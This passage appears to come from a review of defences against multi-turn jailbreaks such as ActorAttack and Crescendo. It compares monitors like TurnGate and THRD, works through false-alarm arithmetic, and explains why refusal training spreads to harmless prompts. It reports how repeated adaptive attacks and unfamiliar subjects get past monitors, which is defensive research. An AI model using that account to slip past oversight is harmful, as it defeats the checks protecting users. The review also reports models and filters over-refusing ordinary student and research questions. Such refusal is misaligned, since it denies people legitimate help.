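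Hu and colleagues trained the filter on conversations from attempts to jailbreak GPT-3.5 Turbo with ActorAttack, Crescendo and Opposite-day. They then used it to protect other models, with η set to 0.001.

| Tested model | ActorAttack, before → after | Crescendo, before → after | XSTest refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.5% → 4.0% | 56.0% → 23.5% | 7.8% → 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26.0% | 0.4% → 2.6% |
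| o1 | 51.0% → 9.0% | 44.5% → 28.0% | 3.9% → 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% → 4.0% | 21.5% → 12.0% | 5.2% → 7.4% |

These success rates are among the lowest reported for ActorAttack, and the apparent harm to legitimate users is small. GPT-4o refused only about five more XSTest prompts, and its MT-Bench score fell from 9.35 to 8.77.

The effect on legitimate users looks very different on MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions are almost all harmless. With η at 0, Llama 3 8B scored 64.5 on MMLU, close to its original 66.0, and ActorAttack succeeded on 12% of requests. Raising η to 0.001 cut the attack's success rate to 4%, but the MMLU score fell to 46.7. On Phi-4, the same change lowered the MMLU score from 76.7 to 56.1.

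Both models lost about 27% of the score they had with η at 0, as would happen if the stricter threshold blocked a further 27% of the questions regardless of the model. Many ordinary exam questions must therefore have had filter scores within a thousandth of the cut-off. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to general-knowledge questions without context, which were absent from the filter's training data.

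The same thing would presumably happen in front of GPT-4o, since the filter's decision doesn't depend on the model behind it, but the published results for GPT-4o don't include MMLU. XSTest measures mistakes on prompts that look dangerous, not on questions from a student revising for a chemistry exam, so a developer who saw only its 2.6% figure might wrongly conclude that the filter was nearly harmless to users. Setting η to 0 looks like the better choice for most products.

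Two other results limit what we can conclude from the low success rates. When Hu and colleagues left ActorAttack and Opposite-day out of the training data, ActorAttack succeeded on 17.5% of requests against Llama 3 8B. That is still far below 42.5%, but supervised fine-tuning with the same attacks left out did almost as well (18%). Crescendo was in the training data, yet it still succeeded on roughly a quarter of requests against three of the four commercial models.

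The filter also ignores the assistant's replies except during training, and builds its running summary from the user's questions alone. It therefore gives the next question the same rating whether the bakery assistant answered the question about flour with a general remark about rye or named the exact mill and grade.

### Checking the reply before the user receives it

In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that a monitor has to consider the assistant's reply, because the same questions can be safe or dangerous depending on the answers. Their monitor, TurnGate, receives the conversation so far, the new question and the assistant's draft reply. It either passes the reply to the user or replaces it with a refusal.

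It is meant to block at the *closure turn*, the first turn at which the conversation would contain enough information for a capable person to carry out the harmful aim:

t* = the smallest t for which Suff(x_t, g) = 1

Here x_t is everything up to and including the drafted reply, g is the harmful aim, and Suff is 1 if the information is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. A harmless conversation has no such turn, so t* is infinite.

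This rule allows more than SafeMTData's. Under SafeMTData's rule, the bakery's assistant would refuse before naming the secret loaf's flour, whereas TurnGate should wait until the details add up to a usable recipe. Waiting means fewer innocent customers are refused, but it reveals details that the bakery may have wanted to protect individually.

Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate on their own dataset, which fills the main gap in SafeMTData by including harmless conversations on similar subjects. They started with 400 harmful requests about chemistry and cybersecurity and 400 harmless ones that use the same technical vocabulary. An automated agent then conducted up to 20 conversations for each request, producing 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations. They used a model to label the point at which a harmful conversation contained enough information to fulfil the request.

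The monitor is a language model with 4 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning first taught it to label each turn, and reinforcement learning then scored its decisions like this:

| Decision | Before the closure turn | At the closure turn | In a harmless conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Reward | Penalty | Reward |
| Block | Penalty, smaller near the closure turn | Reward | Penalty |

The penalty for blocking too early can be c(1 − t/t*), where c is a constant, t is the turn at which the defence blocks, and t* is the closure turn. If the closure turn is 4, the penalty is c/2 for blocking at turn 2 and c/4 for blocking at turn 3.

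The results below come from requests that were not in the training data.

| Monitor | Harmful: missed | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: blocked at closure | Harmless: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, conversation and drafted reply | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2, questions only | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 35.2% |
| Small model trained on whole-conversation labels | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 39.1% |
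| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% | 16.0% |
| TurnGate | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 16.6% |

TurnGate stopped 82% of the harmful conversations in time. Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose filter, stopped almost none, even though it received the full history. Seeing the whole conversation evidently doesn't help a monitor that hasn't been trained to recognise such attacks.

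Shen and colleagues attribute TurnGate's improvement during reinforcement learning to more accurate timing, but the table only partly supports this. The share of conversations it missed fell by 20 percentage points, while the share it blocked too early rose by about 13 points and the share it blocked at the right turn rose by only 7, so TurnGate mostly became quicker to block.

Blocking a conversation early has a drawback even when the conversation is harmful, because an innocent person might have asked exactly the same things up to that point.

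The argument for including the drafted reply is stronger than the evidence that it helps. GPT-5.2 missed nearly twice as many harmful conversations when it received the replies as when it received only the questions, but it also blocked fewer harmless ones, and its instructions differed between the two conditions. The main results don't compare TurnGate with a copy trained the same way on questions alone, which would isolate the effect of the replies.

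ActorAttack can start from any subject, so it matters how well TurnGate works on subjects it wasn't trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of harmful cybersecurity conversations, against 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. The version trained on cybersecurity missed 41.2% of harmful chemistry conversations, against 11.8% for the one trained on chemistry, and blocked 26.1% of harmless chemistry conversations instead of 2.6%. In both tests, the version trained on the other subject missed between two and four times as many attacks, though Shen and colleagues call the decline moderate.

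An adaptive attacker working against a model protected by TurnGate succeeded on 26% of requests in one round of attempts and on just under 68% after five rounds. If the rounds had been independent, the total would have been 1 − 0.74⁵, or 78%, so repeated attempts helped nearly as much as independent ones would have. A company that can track an account across sessions could count the blocks on it and intervene before the fifth round. These tests used other multi-turn attacks, so TurnGate's success against ActorAttack is unknown.

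Checking each reply before showing it can also make users wait longer. Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate adds negligible delay, but chat products usually display a reply while the model is still writing it. A monitor that needs the finished draft would delay the display until the whole text is written.

### Monitors that warn instead of blocking

*THRD* (2026) avoids the wait by checking each reply after the user has received it. One component labels the whole history safe or unsafe. Another assesses whether the latest reply could help somebody do harm, even if it broke no rule. A bad result raises the risk score at the next turn but doesn't withdraw the reply. The reasoning is that one slightly helpful answer rarely completes an attack. In the bakery example, the assistant would be more guarded about the proving time once a customer had learned the flour. The check comes too late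 when a single reply can do serious damage.

According to *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), THRD combines the risk of the current message, the history and the reply into one number in which older turns count for less. *Cognitive Firewall* objects to such single scores, and cites an analysis showing that an average of the risks at each turn can't be sufficient. For example, conversations with risk scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 both average 3, even though risk rises in the first and falls in the second. Giving recent turns more weight, as THRD does, helps with this particular problem. *Cognitive Firewall* proposes separate checks on the user's intent, on claims made in the conversation and on consistency, plus a check on the reply. The important difference between monitors is how much information they discard before deciding, since any monitor that blocks must eventually reach a single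 decision.

Other monitors advise the assistant but leave the decision to it. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) trains a moderator on human-labelled conversations, and the moderator warns the assistant when it finds signs of a hidden purpose. The paper reports that this reduced attack success by 51.2% and left the assistant's abilities largely intact.

TrajSafe, from *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), similarly uses a monitor that reasons about the conversation at each turn, then writes feedback for the assistant and an explanation. Its training includes harmless goals as well as malicious ones, because aggressive intervention leads to over-refusal.

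When the monitor is uncertain, advising the assistant works better than blocking. If the monitor flags that a customer may want the secret recipe, the assistant can explain how rye bread works in general and leave out the recipe's details. But the protection then depends on the assistant following the advice, and models sometimes identify a harmful purpose and answer anyway.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

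Over-refusal is a particular problem when defending against ActorAttack because the attack's questions resemble legitimate research. Its six types of actor could all be topics in a history book, and historians, journalists and students often ask about them, even when the subject is a terrorist group or a chemical weapon.

Suppose a company's model has 100,000 conversations a day on sensitive subjects, and one in 1,000 is an attack. A monitor catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly stops 1% of the other conversations.

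- Attacks stopped: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Legitimate conversations stopped: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

Only 90 of the 1,089 people it stops, or about 8%, are attackers. In general, if r is the share of attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of stopped conversations that are attacks is

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

The company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.09% for even half of the stopped conversations to be real attacks. Catching every attack at the same false-alarm rate would raise the share of real attacks only from 8% to 9%.

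With TurnGate's measured rates, the monitor would stop 82 attacks and nearly 16,600 legitimate conversations, or about 200 for each attack. This probably overstates how many legitimate conversations it would stop, because Shen and colleagues chose harmless conversations that resembled harmful ones, and most conversations on sensitive subjects would be easier to recognise as innocent. But the measured rate of false alarms may be realistic for people whose work most resembles an attack.

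It also matters whether a false-alarm rate is measured per message or per conversation. If a filter wrongly stops 1% of messages, and its mistakes are independent, a student who asks 20 questions has an 18% chance of being stopped at least once.

In the example, the monitor stops 11 legitimate conversations for every attack. That is easily justified if the attack could have helped somebody make a biological weapon, but not if it would have produced an insulting essay. A company could reasonably run a strict monitor on a few extremely dangerous subjects and a lenient one elsewhere, and offer verified researchers a way to get past a mistaken block.

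Shen and colleagues describe a harmless conversation, of the kind a sociology student might have, that three of four monitors blocked, each at a different question. The user asks three questions about the sociology of cross-border drug trafficking, covering communities, family networks and law enforcement. Qwen Guard, a general-purpose filter, blocked the first question. A GPT-5.2 monitor that received only the questions blocked the second, and one that also received the replies blocked the third. TurnGate let the whole conversation through. The example is hand-picked, however, and TurnGate stopped a sixth of the harmless conversations in the test.

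### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Models also over-refuse without an outside monitor. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that compared training methods on SafeMTData, trace the problem to how refusal training generalises. They fine-tuned three small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then gave safe replies to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that superficially resembled harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means closing a program.

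When a model learns to refuse prompt x, its probability of refusing another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity between the two:

change in P(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how much adjusting the model's weights for one prompt also changes its answer to another. Lu and colleagues found that K between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes started high and stayed high throughout ordinary safety training, so teaching the model to refuse the harmful prompts also made it more likely to refuse the harmless ones.

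Their remedy adds a stage of *contrastive learning* before safety training. This trains a model to give members of the same group similar internal representations and members of different groups dissimilar ones. The groups were 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless look-alikes from XSTest. Ordinary safety training followed, using different harmful prompts.

Llama 3 8B then answered 85% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a large test of over-refusal, up from 59% with safety training alone. Its rate of safe replies to harmful prompts fell from 93% to 91%. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of OR-Bench prompts answered rose from 34% to 71%, while the rate of safe replies fell from 95% to 94%.

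Lu and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of just adding the harmless look-alikes to the ordinary training data. OR-Bench compliance stayed at 59% on Llama 3 8B but rose to 53% on Qwen 2.5 7B. If conversations behave the same way, adding harmless dialogues to SafeMTData might not be enough, and a developer might also have to train the model to represent harmful and harmless dialogues differently.

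Despite these gains, the contrastively trained Llama model did worse on two other measures. A model judge preferred its answers to those of the ordinary safety-trained model in only 46% of comparisons, and its accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, fell from 45% to 39%. SCANS, an earlier method that adjusts a model's internal activations while it runs, did about as well on OR-Bench (86%) but lost somewhat more safety (88%). All these tests used single prompts. A question about the mill might be harmless at the start of one conversation but ask for the last missing detail in another, so separating prompts into two groups can't fully defend against ActorAttack.

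### Judging the content of the answer

In 2025, OpenAI took another approach with GPT-5, called safe-completion training. A model trained to choose between complying and refusing relies heavily on what the user seems to want. Safe-completion training also takes into account the content of the answer, and encourages the model to be as helpful as it can within the safety rules.

If a user asks how long the secret loaf proves, the bakery's assistant could give the usual range for rye breads without revealing the bakery's own figure. That would help a home baker while telling a recipe thief only what any baking book contains. Because the assistant wouldn't have to guess which of them was asking, this avoids much of the false-alarm problem, where an innocent person gets nothing because the assistant misjudged their intent.

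Safe-completion training has a weakness against ActorAttack because several individually acceptable answers can together supply the withheld content. The training therefore has to evaluate each answer together with everything the model has already revealed, much as TurnGate's sufficiency test does. GPT-5 resisted ActorAttack better than GPT-4o, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to safe completions.

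Counting refusals is also an incomplete measure of the benefit to users. Lu and colleagues, like many researchers, detect refusals by looking for stock phrases, so their method would count three paragraphs of generalities as an answer to a journalist's precise question. A better test would ask people in the user's line of work whether they could use the replies.
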